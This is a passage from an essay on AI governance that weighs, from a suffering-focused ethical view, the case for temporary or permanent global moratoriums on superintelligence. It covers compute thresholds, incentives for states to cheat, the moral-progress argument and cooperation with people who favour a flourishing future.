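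Like forgoing superintelligence, an effective global moratorium would block every way superintelligence could lead to suffering, though only while the moratorium lasted. People could still build superintelligence later if they learned how to do it safely.

A ban would have to be extremely strict. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls by about two thirds each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, a system that takes 3,900 chips to train today would take only 16 in five years, which is the most that the draft agreement would let anyone keep unmonitored. They therefore want to restrict research, though they dislike doing so. They also acknowledge that existing chips would let a country that broke the agreement move quickly. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a country that cheated might need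 a decade or more to rebuild them.

Even this would not remove the temptation to cheat. In online discussions of *AI 2040*, one participant noted that a secret project with 100,000 chips wouldn't give a country much of an advantage if legal AI kept progressing, but might give it a decisive one if everyone else had dismantled their chips. Another asked what would keep a deal stable if both governments knew how to build a superintelligence cheaply and could run one without the other finding out.

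As its supporters argue, a well-enforced global moratorium would probably avoid most of the ways a partial one could backfire. But Vinding's doubts are about realistic pauses, and campaigners can't choose which kind governments adopt. If a campaign were three times as likely to produce a harmful partial ban as an effective global one, it would reduce expected suffering only if the global ban prevented more than three times as much suffering as the partial ban added. Someone could still reasonably campaign for a ban if they expected a partial one to be mostly harmless, or thought the great powers were unlikely to settle for one.

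### Suffering-focused people who support a ban

Some people do support a ban mainly because of suffering. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum supports Pause AI much more to prevent intense suffering, including s-risks, than to prevent extinction. This person would still prefer campaigners to talk about extinction, because they think the public would understand it better and it would be less likely to backfire in ways that worry suffering-focused researchers. *AI doomers should raise hell* gives the opposite advice, and neither source offers a test of which message works better.

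The open letter on decelerating AI bases its case partly on moral progress. It invites the reader to imagine being King Ferdinand or Queen Isabella in 1492, when Columbus offers plans for a superintelligence that will follow its builder's values. Spain was then expelling its Jews and would soon commit atrocities in the Americas, so a modern reader would surely refuse. Our descendants may feel the same about us because of factory farming. The letter proposes a few decades of slower progress, and it accepts researchers' need for real models to work on as a reasonable objection to stopping completely and indefinitely.

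The letter gives a good reason to distrust alignment with present-day values, but delay helps only if values improve in the meantime, and Spain's later rulers were not always kinder than earlier ones. People who find this argument convincing also have a reason to work directly on moral attitudes, as Vinding recommends.

Sander Beckers comes closer than either of them to a permanent refusal. *AAAI* ("an Argument Against Artificial Intelligence") argues that the mere possibility of people causing extreme suffering to an AI deserves serious consideration, even if it is very unlikely, and concludes that humanity should not attempt to create an AI. Anyone who accepts this has to explain why such a small probability should decide the matter. Like Metzinger's moratorium, the argument is about artificial experience rather than superintelligence as such.

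### Cooperation with people who want a flourishing future

A permanent ban would deny people who want a vast and happy future nearly everything they hope for. Suffering-focused people are a small minority and need help from that larger group, for example to get fail-safe designs into real systems. This is one reason Althaus and Gloor advised suffering-focused people in 2016 to cooperate with those who want humanity to settle space.

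Gloor suggests that people with different values should help one another whenever they can do a lot of good with little sacrifice. Parents who want many children should take reasonable care that none of them will be predictably miserable, and Gloor thinks people who want to fill the universe with happy beings have a similar responsibility to guard against s-risks. A campaign to stop them altogether might make them less willing to accept that responsibility.

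In late 2026, this was a good reason not to campaign for a permanent ban but a weak one against a temporary ban, because many people who wanted the benefits of advanced AI were also asking for a delay. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers" and that enjoying the abundance from AI required avoiding the risks. A suffering-focused person who joined them would be cooperating with people who want a flourishing future.

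A researcher who wants an AI company to adopt safer designs may need its trust, and may become reluctant to criticise it. The open letter raises the concern that many people who privately favour slowing down stay silent for fear of losing jobs, funding or influence. One answer is for people with access to the companies to work on design while others campaign.

Campaigners could also try to change the campaign's demands. If Leighton and Veldran are right about society's moral blind spots, proof that people can control a superintelligence shouldn't be enough to lift a ban. The campaign could also demand evidence that the superintelligence's makers know which digital minds can suffer, and binding rules to protect animals and those minds. These conditions might lose the campaign some support, especially from people who want AI soon or don't believe software can suffer.
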